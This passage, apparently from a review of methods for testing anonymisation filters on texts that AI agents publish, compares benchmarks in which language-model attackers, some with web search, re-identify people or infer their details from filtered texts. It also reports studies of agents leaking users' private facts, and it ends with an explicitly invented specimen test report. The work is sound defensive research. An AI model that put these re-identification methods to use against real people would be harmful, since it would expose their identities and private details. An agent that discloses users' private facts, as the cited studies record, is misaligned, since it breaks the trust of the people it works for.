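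Chew and colleagues also show how hard such hints are to write. Without any filter, the attacker could identify only 5 per cent of the people in their first version of the implied texts in Malaysian English. They corrected 61 of the 100 conversations by hand to strengthen the clues, which raised the rate to 35 per cent. They left the implied Malay texts out of the main comparison because the rate there was 7 per cent.

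All four creators of RAT-Bench worked on the Malaysian version, so it extends the original rather than independently confirming it. Restrictions on the census data prevent the team from releasing the texts. But the Malaysian version changed the country, the writer and the attacker, and language models again gave the best balance between protecting people and preserving the text.

### Sample size and the choice of people

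With 100 texts, Presidio's rate of 41 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ten percentage points. Its rise to 77 per cent on non-standard details is far too large to be due to chance. But Azure's lead over GPT-4.1 on standard details (22 against 26 per cent) is too small to show which is better.

The benchmark's own repeats show similar variation. On the 50 English texts in the language comparison, Presidio scored 48 per cent instead of 41, and Azure scored 16 instead of 22. The attacker's behaviour also adds some uncertainty. When *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* repeated 17 attacks on the same day, the outcome changed in none of them with GPT-5.1, one with GPT-5.4-mini and two with Gemini 3 Flash.

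The rates also can't show how often an average person would be identifiable, because the test uses nearly unique people, while most people share five such details with many others. Re-identification recall avoids that problem, but it would probably be higher for the same filter on a mix of people that included less extreme cases, because nearly unique people are harder to protect. If four people fit a description, hiding the subject's sex might raise the number to eight, which passes the k = 5 threshold. If the expected number of others who fit is only 0.2, hiding the sex raises it to about 0.4, and the person is still easy to identify.

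### Artificial conversations and coarse locations

The model-written texts are sometimes implausible. In one, a patient born on 26 November 2025 tells the doctor that he stays up late playing games or doing homework. In another, a speaker says "I work in personal care and service occupations", which uses the name of a census category. Such wording makes it easy for the attacker to match a guess to the record. People usually describe their work in their own words, which could make the detail harder for both the filter and the attacker to recognise.

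The benchmark's locations are also less precise than those in many real drafts. The state is the only location among its nine quasi-identifiers. In a state of six million people, about 205 others share a given birthdate, so a filter that leaves only the state and birthdate has protected the person. In the earlier example of a ZIP code with 10,000 people, the expected number of others was 0.34, so RAT-Bench would understate the risk of leaving in a birthdate next to a postcode. The Malaysian version includes postcodes in its risk calculation, but the team had to assign them at random in proportion to district population.

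The random birthdays are a smaller concern. Real births are spread fairly evenly over the year, and Golle made the same assumption.

The benchmark's code comes with only a 100-row sample of the population file, and Krčo and colleagues instruct users to download the full file to get accurate risk scores.

### The age of the attacker

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models are much better at drawing conclusions from scattered clues. Krčo and colleagues tried later GPT models as attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess personal details, so they kept GPT-4.1.

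The age of the attacking model probably matters most for implied details. All the people in those texts are nearly unique if a reader picks up every hint, yet GPT-4.1 identified only 32 per cent of them from the unfiltered versions. A newer model would probably identify more. Because most filters left the hints almost untouched, the rate after filtering would rise too, and Presidio's 30 per cent could be far too low. A stronger model would make less difference for standard details, since GPT-4.1 already identified everyone before filtering, but it could still identify more people from the filtered versions by working out masked details from their context.

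The attacker in RAT-Bench also had no web search. *AgentDoxx* points out that earlier evaluations of filters built on language models, including the iterative method, all had this limitation. Search couldn't find the people in RAT-Bench because they are partly invented, but it could help an attacker interpret a clue. For example, a text may mention a local landmark or minor festival that the model wouldn't recognise from memory but could look up to infer the person's state or ethnic background.

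## Results on court, clinical and online texts

RAT-Bench uses artificial conversations about nearly unique people. Other researchers have tested filters on court judgments, hospital letters, emails and online posts, and their results seem to conflict. In one test on judgments, a filter removed almost every direct identifier, but an attacker could still infer about two thirds of the personal details. In a test on German hospital letters, the attackers learned almost nothing after filtering. Much of the difference is because the attackers were looking for different things.

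### Inferring details from masked judgments

SPIA, the benchmark in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, consists of 144 judgments from TAB and 531 synthetic online texts. Annotators recorded up to 15 types of detail about each of the 1,712 people in them, from phone numbers to nationality and education. They included details a reader would have to infer. The filter tests used all the judgments and 151 of the online texts.

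The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a filtered text, lists the people in it and guesses each person's details. A second model matches these people to those in the original text. A correct guess earns one point, and a less precise one, such as "California" for "Los Angeles", earns half a point. Anyone the attacker doesn't find counts as fully protected.

The paper works through an example with three people:

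| Person | Details in the original | Attacker's points | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Third, not found | 3 | 0 | 100% |

The collective protection rate is 1 − (2 + 1.5 + 0) / (4 + 2 + 3), or 61 per cent. The individual rate is the average of the last column, 58 per cent.

The benchmark compares four methods: Longformer, the detector trained on TAB, and three that rely on a language model. One of these gives the model a list of types to redact, another repeatedly edits the text to defeat a simulated attacker, and the last simply paraphrases. With six models for each of the three, there are 19 configurations in all. These are some of the results on judgments:

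| Filter | Direct identifiers removed | Quasi-identifiers removed | Details protected, everyone | Details protected, applicant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 99.7% | 92.3% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1, list of types | 100% | 99.1% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1, repeated editing | 100% | 88.1% | 36% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B, paraphrasing | 86.9% | 91.9% | 68% | 21% |

Longformer's token recall was 0.94 and its collective protection rate was 0.33, a gap of 0.61. The paper reports that this gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.61 across the 19 configurations, but its results include a gap of 0.08. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the online texts, token recall was 0.21 and protection was 0.13. The smallest gap came from the least protective filter on those texts, so a small gap does not show that a filter works well.

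Protection was often better on the online texts, which average 260 characters, against about 3,900 for the judgments. Longformer protected 60 per cent of the details in the online texts. Most methods fully protected details with a fixed format, such as phone and passport numbers, and nearly all the remaining risk came from details like occupation and nationality.

### Details that annotators left readable

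Longformer removed almost everything that TAB's annotators had marked, so most of the attacker's correct guesses must have come from text the annotators had left unmarked. Some of that text states a detail outright. For example, pronouns reveal a person's sex, and both TAB's guidelines and the prompt with a list of types exclude them. Sex makes up 12 per cent of the details that SPIA records in the judgments.

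Some of the text that a filter leaves readable hints at details it masked. For example, after a filter removes the word "lawyer", the phrase "representing the applicant" still reveals the profession, and an attacker can infer a university degree from that.

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from unmarked details. Sex, education, occupation and position, the types most likely to survive in pronouns and descriptions of court roles, make up 43 per cent of the details in the judgments. Even if the attacker inferred all of them, they would account for only 43 of the 67 percentage points that Longformer failed to protect, so at least 24 points must come from other types, such as nationality, location and age.

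The annotators marked the judgments to protect the applicant, so the applicant's own score is another check. Longformer protected 38 per cent of the applicants' details, only five points more than for everyone. If an applicant has six details and the attacker always infers the sex, leaving sex out of the count would raise the applicant's protection to about 46 per cent. Unmarked details explain part of the gap, but a large gap probably remains even for the person the masking was meant to protect. A direct test would score only the details the annotators marked.

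SPIA measures attribute inference, so a protection rate of 33 per cent also doesn't mean that a reader could name two thirds of the people. Learning that an unnamed judge is a man with a degree, for example, doesn't identify him. SPIA also weights all details equally, so a government lawyer's sex counts as much as an applicant's name. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reporting results separately for more and less sensitive types of detail. The 33 per cent figure is good evidence that span recall doesn't measure inference, but weak evidence about re-identification.

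### People the filter wasn't asked to protect

A judgment in SPIA describes four people on average, but the repeated-editing method tries to protect only the applicant. With five of the six models, it protected a larger share of the applicants' details than of everyone's. The largest difference was with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which protected 47 per cent of the applicants' details and 36 per cent of everyone's. The second figure includes the applicants, so the share for the other people was below 36 per cent.

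The pattern reversed on the online texts, where the method aimed to protect the author. It protected everyone's details six to nine points better than the author's, because short posts often mention other people only in relation to the author. For example, when the filter changed "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others", it protected Lisa as well.

Gemma's paraphrases show why a single score can mislead. They had the highest collective protection rate of any filter on the judgments (68 per cent), yet protected only 21 per cent of the applicants' details. They also had the lowest usefulness score. Gemma may have omitted minor figures such as lawyers and officials, who would count as fully protected. Someone testing an agent's case summaries should therefore report results for the main subject and for other people separately.

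### Finding a record from three known facts

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tests the risk that someone who already knows something about a person can use it to find that person's record and learn the rest. In one example, someone knows that a woman goes to a book club, sleeps in most mornings and lost her job as a physical therapist three months ago. They can use these facts to find her filtered medical record, which also describes her mood and marijuana use.

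The test has four steps:

1. A language model splits each original record into single claims.
2. The program picks three claims at random and rewords them, to imitate what an acquaintance might know.
3. For each claim, a search program finds the filtered record closest in meaning, and the record with the most matches wins.
4. A language model checks how much of the original information is still in that record. The result is a score from 0 (everything) to 1 (nothing).

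The team used MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Azure's tool for removing personal data scored 0.26 on MedQA, so the team concludes that it failed to protect 74 per cent of the information.

The 74 per cent figure measures how much of a description survives, not how many people a stranger could identify. MedQA's patients are characters in exam questions, such as "a 24-year-old woman" with a list of symptoms. A tool that looks for names and addresses has little to remove, and the symptoms have to stay because nobody could answer the question without them. The attack is also easier than a real one, because the three known facts come from the record itself.

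Xin and colleagues also tested artificial records written by a model trained on the originals, and found that 48 per cent of the information was still recoverable. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, gave the strongest protection. But the resulting notes were less helpful for answering MedQA questions than having no notes.

### Strong protection in hospital letters and emails

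In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents. They used 400 German hospital discharge letters, the 1,268 judgments in TAB, 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron, and a collection of news and other texts in three languages. Their recommended filter combines 13 detectors and replaces anything at least one of them flags. In the letters, it missed one of 2,800 mentions of people.

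The team then tried to recover identities. One attack, which compares how often each invented name appears with how common real names are, recovered nobody. Another, a linkage attack, compares the words around a replaced name with the words around known people's names in other documents. On the emails, it ranked the right person first for 72 per cent of queries before filtering and 0.9 per cent afterwards. Training it on labelled examples raised the rate after filtering to 3.9 per cent. A random guess would be right 0.03 per cent of the time.

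Maier's newsletter post *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) concludes that, with enough detectors, this kind of filtering has become "very safe" for clinical text. The evidence is stronger for the emails than for the clinical letters. On the letters, the linkage attack found the right person for just 2.7 per cent of queries before filtering, so filtering could lower that rate by very little. More than half of the patients appeared in only one letter each, and the letters used much the same words about everyone. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero result reflects the letters more than the protection from filtering.

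The letters were also partly artificial, because the team had inserted names into an already de-identified version. Dates made up 85 per cent of the marked words, but the filter left them in by design and the scores excluded them. Someone who knew when a patient was in hospital might use those dates to find that patient's letter. Not counting dates, 9.5 per cent of the letters still contained an identifier.

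#### What the 13 detectors contributed

The emails show how much the strong result depends on combining detectors. The team varied how many had to agree before the filter replaced a word:

| Detectors that must flag a word | Recall on people | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 13 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| At least two | 83.1% | 5.1% |
| All | 4.4% | 25.5% |

Requiring two detectors to agree also increased the number of names left in the emails from 152 to 1,816. Maier concludes that developers should "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement". This is sound advice against attacks that depend on missed names, but it helps less against attackers who use details that none of the detectors is designed to find.

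Because the filter replaces everything that any detector flags, it also changed 13 per cent of the harmless words in the letters and 38 per cent in the emails. A public post with that many wrong words would rarely be worth publishing. In the news and other texts, the filter's recall for people was 99 per cent in English but 88 per cent in Arabic.

### Two attacks on the same judgments

SPIA and the German study both used TAB, and both started from filters that removed nearly all the names. In the German study, a language model had to match one replaced name in a judgment to the right person among ten candidates. It was right 99.5 per cent of the time on the original judgments and 11 per cent after filtering, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

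This is consistent with SPIA's finding that most details remain inferable. An attacker may work out that an applicant is a Polish man in his fifties without being able to identify him. The German test measured whether the attacker could choose the name, while SPIA measured how much it could learn about the person. The attacker had no search engine in either test, so the results don't show whether it could have found the name from the details.

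The 11 per cent also depends on the filter's use of invented names. With masks such as "[PERSON]", the model was right 34 per cent of the time. Maier and colleagues suggest that the model remembered the published judgments and that the invented names misled it. But anyone who knows how the filter works can turn the invented names back into masks, and for TAB this gives exactly the same text as masking. For such a reader, 34 per cent is the better estimate. On the hospital letters, which aren't freely available online, the model was right only 12 per cent of the time with masks, as one would expect if it had relied on memory to identify people in the judgments.

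A narrower test on TAB gave an even more favourable result. *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization* (Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) used a detector with 93 per cent token recall and compared four ways of replacing the detected text with new words. Human raters judged 90 to 100 per cent of the sentences anonymous. But the raters were four of the paper's authors, and they saw 40 separate sentences, so they couldn't combine details spread across a court judgment.

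### Masking the phrases that attackers use

The web-search attacks in *AgentDoxx*, a study from Northeastern University, show which edits work best on the details that remain in interviews without names. They don't provide another comparison with span recall, because the filters had no names to remove and the paper doesn't report their recall.

The next table gives the average success rate of 12 attackers on 143 interviews, and the re-identification recall that follows from it:

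| Edit | Characters changed | Average attacker success | Re-identification recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | – |
| Presidio | 0.4% | 62% | 17% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.5% | 46% | 39% |
| Redacting passages chosen by a trained model | 2.6% | 35% | 53% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.9% | 34% | 54% |

Presidio found little to mask because the identifying passages were mostly ordinary phrases. To find these passages, the team gave a language model the attackers' search queries and results and had it mark the text that had led to them. They then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to mark similar passages in other interviews.

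The small model's redactions protected about three times as many people as Presidio's. The model had an advantage because it learned from the same attackers that later tested it, and the paper calls for tests with new ones. Even so, the strongest attacker named 56 per cent of the subjects. Replacing details with false ones did slightly better on average, but the program that inserted them had a list of each person's true details, which a real filter wouldn't have.

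The risk also varied with the subject's occupation. In the full set of unfiltered interviews, attackers confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of professors on average, but 6 per cent of actors. A professor's university and publications are easy to search for and often fit only one person, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast. A filter that looks safe on interviews with actors could therefore fail on interviews with professors.

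Another approach is for the filter to assess who could be identified. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, built such a filter for prompts that people send to outside chatbots. It uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with written rules based on the GDPR. The model removes details that the request doesn't need and replaces others with invented or vaguer ones. As a last resort, it masks a detail if it estimates that fewer than five people or organisations fit the description.

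On 127 test prompts, the filter neutralised 90 per cent of implied trade secrets, compared with 3 per cent for Presidio. This is the paper's headline result, but it concerns company secrets rather than people. For explicitly stated personal data, the filter neutralised 100 per cent and Presidio 53 per cent.

These percentages can't be compared with attack results. The same model that edited the prompts also judged whether a risk remained, although human experts checked its judgements. Nobody tried to identify a real person, and the group sizes were the model's estimates. One of the hardest cases was a description of a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular list of publications. The human experts couldn't agree whether it fitted one person or more than five. A web-search attack would have settled this better.

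The study is more informative about damage to technical text. Presidio mistook part of a line of code for a web address and broke the line. The language model left that line intact, but in another prompt it changed the name of a program and kept the error code. The chatbot's advice was useless because the error code applied only to the original program. An agent that posts fault reports would have the same problem if its filter replaced a product's name with an invented one.

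The language model took 14 seconds per prompt on average and cost about two cents, while Presidio took 0.03 seconds. That delay matters in a conversation, but much less for an agent that publishes a few posts a day. Grötzner and Tippe found that models small enough to run on an ordinary computer couldn't follow the rules reliably, and suggested training small models on the larger one's reasoning. The trained model in *AgentDoxx* is some evidence that this could work, though it only has to mark risky passages, not rewrite them.

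## Designing and reporting a test for an agent's publications

Most published results come from conversations, court judgments, hospital letters and interviews. Anyone responsible for an agent that posts to a bug tracker or forum needs results for that agent's own drafts, and will usually have to produce those results themselves. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent across all the data it handles under one privacy policy.

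### How agents' posts differ from documents

A court or hospital starts with a text about a known person, whereas an agent may have gathered the details itself, for instance from a staff page, a conference programme and an old forum profile. Anyone who repeats those searches can find the same person, so a benchmark built from private documents may understate the risk of re-identification.

Agents also have good reasons to name people. According to *Evaluating the risk of sharing a de-identified text*, a guide from NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, a court can often name judges, lawyers and expert witnesses but should usually protect defendants and victims. Similarly, a bug report may credit the maintainer who fixed a fault without naming the customer who reported it. A benchmark that marks every name for removal would reward a filter for deleting the maintainer's name.

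*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) uses a policy for each recipient. Its 5,000 invented messages come with a list of what the sender wants to share, wants to hide or doesn't mind revealing. The sender wants to hide only 39 per cent of the attributes that the messages reveal, so a filter that ignored the policy and flagged them all would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

Links can also reveal a person's identity. Suppose a filter removes every detail about Robin Ashdown from the fault report but leaves a link to a forum thread where Ashdown first complained. Span recall is 100 per cent, but a reader can still find the name by opening the link. The attacker in a test should therefore be able to open every link. Repeating the attack without the links shows how many identifications depend on them.

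Finally, agents often post in reply to others. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) gave 2,533 agents invented private profiles of their users and let them post on a simulated forum for 25 days. They report a privacy violation rate of 45 per cent for OpenAI's models, compared with 20 per cent on an earlier benchmark with single requests. The tasks also differed, so the forum may not explain the whole increase. But agents were several times more likely to disclose something after another agent had, which is a good reason to include replies among the test drafts.

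### Results for filters on working agents

In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested agents on 389 tasks using working copies of email, chat, calendar and social media services. All the records were invented, and each task had a list of facts that the agent should not disclose. In some runs, a second model checked each outgoing message and either passed it, made its details vaguer or blocked it. Three other models judged the final messages, and a task counted as a leak if at least two found a listed fact.

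These are the results for GPT-5.4, with the reduction calculated from the leak rates:

| Protection | Tasks with a leak | Reduction | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | – | 2.68 |
| Privacy instruction to the agent | 27.1% | 19% | 2.67 |
| Audit: is this personally identifiable information (PII) about someone else? | 23.7% | 29% | 2.66 |
| Audit: does the task need this fact? (data minimisation) | 20.5% | 39% | 2.65 |
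| Audit: is it appropriate to share this fact with this recipient for this purpose? (contextual integrity) | 17.3% | 48% | 2.64 |

The rule closest to an ordinary personal-data filter prevented the fewest leaks. With 389 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so for GPT-5.4 alone, the gap between the last two rules could be due to chance. But contextual integrity had the lowest leak rate for all five agents tested.

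A better rule would not stop all the remaining leaks, because the auditor had to list the facts the agent had read before applying the contextual-integrity rule, and it listed only 70.5 per cent of the protected ones. No human checked the scores, and the judges agreed least about the messages audited under this rule (kappa between 0.61 and 0.71).

The 48 per cent reduction concerns tasks in which a listed fact leaked, often to a recipient who already knew whom the message was about, so it does not measure re-identification recall.

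Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested a filter on facts an agent can infer only by combining its memories. Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases. In one, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and a directory entry links the code to a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the agent could needlessly reveal the counselling.

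The filter, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the agent's finished answers and could keep them, delete phrases or substitute a refusal. Out of 5,184 answers across six memory systems, the number that linked the person to the service, place and date fell from 546 to five. On tasks that called for particular content, refusals rose from 10.4 to 13.3 per cent of answers.

This is close to a best case, because the filter received a description of what each task permitted and the names of the prohibited fields. An outbound filter usually has to infer both. The count also covers only complete disclosures, so it omits an answer that revealed the counselling but not the date.

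An average can also hide a loss of usefulness from filtering. In this test, overall task completion rose because 84 of the 288 tasks required the agent to leave out unrelated personal details, which the filter helped it do. On the other 204 tasks, completion fell from 13.6 to 12.0 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. A tester should therefore report usefulness separately for tasks that don't reward deletion.

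### Writing the test drafts

It is best to choose the details before writing the text, because people who look for risky combinations afterwards miss most of them. In *QuasiLeak-Bench*, unaided human reviewers found 17 per cent of the combinations that senders wanted to hide. Presidio, OpenAI's Privacy Filter and a version of GLiNER each found less than 1 per cent of the individual clues.

In one of the benchmark's messages, a guest asks a host for a cold fridge, a juice box by the bed and a list of carbohydrate amounts, which together suggest diabetes. To build such a message, a program first checks that each clue is weak evidence alone but that the clues together are strong evidence. A language model then writes the text around them. In a comparison on 200 plans, 78 per cent of the messages written this way passed quality checks, against 55.5 per cent when a model produced the clues and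 text together.

A re-identification test can follow the same order with a different check. The tester picks details that each fit many people but together fit fewer than five, then has the agent write the post. The agent should work with its usual tools and instructions so the drafts resemble what it would publish.

Invented people are suitable for scoring spans and estimating k. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) provides 100,000 invented adults with consistent households, employers and life events, which makes it easier to write a series of posts or a draft about two colleagues. The collection doesn't match the make-up of a real population, so k has to be estimated from official statistics.

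Testing an agent's publications against web-search attacks requires real people who consent. *Profiling for Pennies* recruited 30 first authors of papers at a computer science conference and checked every collected detail by hand. Researchers are unusually easy to find online, so a tester should recruit people like those the agent writes about. The tester should also keep the drafts about them offline, because a later attacker might find the drafts.

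The drafts should differ in ways that can expose different faults:

| What to vary | Example | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Which details appear | Postcode with birthdate, or employer with job title | The filter leaves in an identifying combination |
| How the text states them | "14 March 1987", or the same date in words | The filter recognises only standard forms |
| People per draft | A customer and the colleague who helped | The filter protects only the main subject |
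| Posts per person | Three updates, with or without a shared fault number | Readers can combine posts that seem safe alone |
| Links | A link to the customer's forum thread | The linked page supplies the name |
| Permission to name | A volunteer who wants credit | The filter removes the name, or leaves an address beside it |

A test should include the same detail written in several ways, because a filter's recall can depend on the format. In a test of deliberately awkward formats, de Bourcy and colleagues measured Privacy Filter's recall at 98 per cent on email and web addresses with "at" or "dot" written out, but 67 per cent on numbers written as words and 63 per cent on details with unusual spacing.

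A series of test posts should include some that readers can link to each other and some that they can't. Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that connected an agent's memories but left the service, place and date visible. For one memory system, the share of cases with a disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent. A fault number can connect public posts in the same way, although few annotators would mark it as personal data.

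The person who marks the drafts needs written rules for such details. When reviewers prepared the interviews in *AgentDoxx*, they removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep the name if the speaker only worked there.

Real drafts from the agent are worth reading first, because they contain local writing habits. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) evaluates a tool that removes racial information from case files before prosecutors decide on charges. The tool's first version leaked such information in 30 per cent of cases, partly because its instructions didn't reliably cover abbreviations like "W/F" for a white woman.

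A test also needs harmless drafts that look much like the others. Each message in *QuasiLeak-Bench* contains two to four decoys, details that seem personal but reveal nothing true about the sender. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection of 232,000 posts from a social network for AI agents, could supply realistic controls. Its creators anonymised personal data but also found passwords and access keys in the posts, so someone should check each control before using it.

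### Decisions to make before testing

The tester should write down the population, the attacker, the threshold for k and the main score before seeing any results, because these choices affect the outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering such choices publicly in advance.

The tester should report the attacker model's version and date, its reasoning setting, its search tool and the number of searches allowed. In *AgentDoxx*, each attacker could make up to ten searches per interview. The tester should also run the same attacker on the unfiltered drafts as a baseline.

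If only confident answers count, the confidence cutoff has to be chosen for each model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a name with "high" confidence, it was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for "very high". For the six strongest attackers with search, accuracy at the two ratings differed by only 7 to 22 percentage points. A tester can set the cutoff using a separate group of drafts.

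Re-identification attacks are affordable for a modest test. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), an agent that identified people from location data took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 per attempt. At that rate, attacking 300 drafts before and after filtering would cost $1,344 and take 170 hours of computing time, which a tester can split across parallel runs.

NAV points out that testers must repeat the attack whenever the filter changes, so a developer might run span scoring on every version and save the attack for versions nearly ready for release. The final test should use drafts that were not used to tune the filter.

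### Scoring the same drafts twice

The tester runs the filter once, saves the output, and applies both span scoring and re-identification scoring to it, pooling any posts that readers could connect. The most informative cases are those where the two scores disagree.

If the filter masked every marked detail but the attacker still identified the person, the tester should find out which clue revealed who they were. It might be a link, an implied occupation or a detail missing from the label list. The attacker's explanation can help, but removing the suspected clue and repeating the attack is a better check.

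If the filter missed a detail but the attacker failed, the miss may be harmless, or the attacker may have overlooked a combination that someone else would notice. An estimate of k helps distinguish the two cases.

An automatic scorer that checks for leaks can mistake invented replacement names for real ones, so *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* changed one tool's invented names to plain placeholders before scoring. That works for counting missed names, but the attacker should receive the text exactly as the filter would publish it.

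### Measuring false alarms

*Hardening x402* (2026), a study of a filter for agents' payments, distinguishes a false pass, which lets personal data out, from a false block, which stops something harmless. A false block usually costs only a delay, while nobody can reliably take back a published name. This justifies accepting some false alarms, but since blocking everything gives perfect recall, a recall figure also needs a measure of what the filter does to harmless text:

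| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or edited controls | Harmless drafts that the filter stops or changes | How much each edit matters |
| Masked harmless text | Characters outside personal details that the filter removes | Whether readers needed them |
| Text similarity | How close the filtered draft is to the original | The loss of one essential word |
| Retained content | Required facts that readers can still learn | Facts that nobody listed |

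The natural measure for a blocking filter is the share of harmless control drafts it blocks, and the test should report it. In use, the share of blocks that are false alarms also depends on how common risky drafts are. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 drafts identify someone, a filter that blocks 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest will block 95 risky drafts and 495 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks will be false alarms.

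The share of harmless text that an editing filter removes is easy to calculate and can differ widely between filters. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* reports that, on primary-care notes, OpenAI's detector removed 11.46 per cent of the non-personal characters, compared with 0.29 per cent for one of the project's own models. Weighted precision gives rarer words more weight, but it doesn't identify the words that readers need.

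NAV suggests measuring similarity by converting both versions of a text into vectors and comparing them. This is quick but, like BLEU, too coarse for short posts where a single word can matter.

Retained content is the better main measure for such posts. Before filtering, the tester lists the facts that readers need, such as "the form rejects valid postcodes". A model then checks whether each fact still follows from the filtered text. *RedacBench* (2026) uses this kind of check to find secrets that survive redaction. Its checker, GPT-4.1-mini, rejected 1.45 per cent of statements that the text supported and accepted 2.62 per cent of those it didn't. These error rates are low enough to compare filters that differ by ten points, but too high to compare filters that differ by one.

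### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a filter leaves 1 per cent of people identifiable. The chance that a test of n independent cases includes none of them is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5 per cent when n is 299. A tester who finds no misses in 299 cases can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the filter leaves at most 1 per cent of people identifiable. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, Kaur gives the required number of cases as 2,995.

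A test with a few misses can still support the claim if it is larger:

| Misses found | Cases needed to show at most 5% | Cases needed to show at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance, since adding cases until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. If a test has no misses, the rule of three approximates the upper confidence limit on the miss rate as 3 divided by the number of cases. With 30 volunteers and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

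These numbers assume independent cases, and variants of one profile are not independent. If a filter doesn't recognise a rare surname, it will probably miss that surname in all 20 drafts about the same person. The drafts help to show which wording causes trouble, but they provide little evidence about other people. A common correction is:

Effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of drafts, m is the number per profile, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same profile. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 records in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.6, are equivalent to only about 48 independent cases. With the same correlation, 300 drafts about 15 people would be equivalent to about 24. Even if the test found no misses, the filter could be failing for roughly 12 per cent of people.

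Repeated attacks on one draft don't create new cases either. Kaur treats an expert's series of attempts as a single trial, because each attempt builds on the last. For margins of error, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within groups. Here, each group would be all the drafts that involve the same person.

Adding more cases cannot make up for unrepresentative drafts. A clean result on 299 short fault reports is weak evidence of how the filter would handle long case histories.

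### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented test of a filter for the booking website's support agent. All the results are made up, including those for the named attacker.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Editing filter, version 2.3, default setting |
| Publications covered | English posts to a public bug tracker |
| Main test | 300 independent cases about 350 invented people: 200 posts about one person each, 50 posts about two people each, and 50 linked series of three posts about one person each |
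| Other drafts | 300 harmless posts, 50 posts that name someone with permission, and 60 posts about consenting volunteers |
| Population and threshold | Residents of Great Britain; k below 5 |
| Who counts as identifiable | Anyone whose direct identifier the attacker recovers, or whose recovered details fit fewer than five people |
| Attacker | GPT-5.6 Terra, released July 2026, highest reasoning setting; tests ran on 1–3 December 2026 |
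| Attacker's sources | Saved copies of linked pages for invented people; up to ten web searches per volunteer |
| Results before filtering | All 350 invented people identifiable; attacker named 42 of 60 volunteers |
| **Span recall** | **94% (2,444 of 2,600 spans)** |
| Entity recall | Direct identifiers 99% (695 of 700); quasi-identifiers 88% (924 of 1,050) |
| **Re-identification recall** | **86% (301 of 350 people); 95% interval 82–90%, grouped by case** |
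| Re-identification recall with web search | 79% (33 of 42 volunteers); 95% interval 64–88% |
| Result for a smaller population | 80% (280 of 350 people) if readers know that the person is one of the site's 200,000 customers |
| Disagreements | 49 people had a missed detail but were not identifiable; 9 were identifiable although the filter masked every marked detail, 5 through an implied occupation and 4 through a link |
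| Refusals | 3 of 720 attacks; a second model completed them |
| **False alarms** | **Filter edited 24 of 300 harmless posts (8%) and blocked 3 (1%)** |
| Retained content | 95% (1,140 of 1,200 required facts) |
| People named with permission | Filter kept the name in 46 of 50 posts, but left a private detail beside it in 6 |
| Assumptions | Readers don't know the person and can't see the customer list, except in the smaller-population result; details are as common as in official statistics |
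| Not tested | Other languages, recognition by colleagues, and links to posts from before the test |
| Next test | After any change to the filter, and no later than March 2027 |
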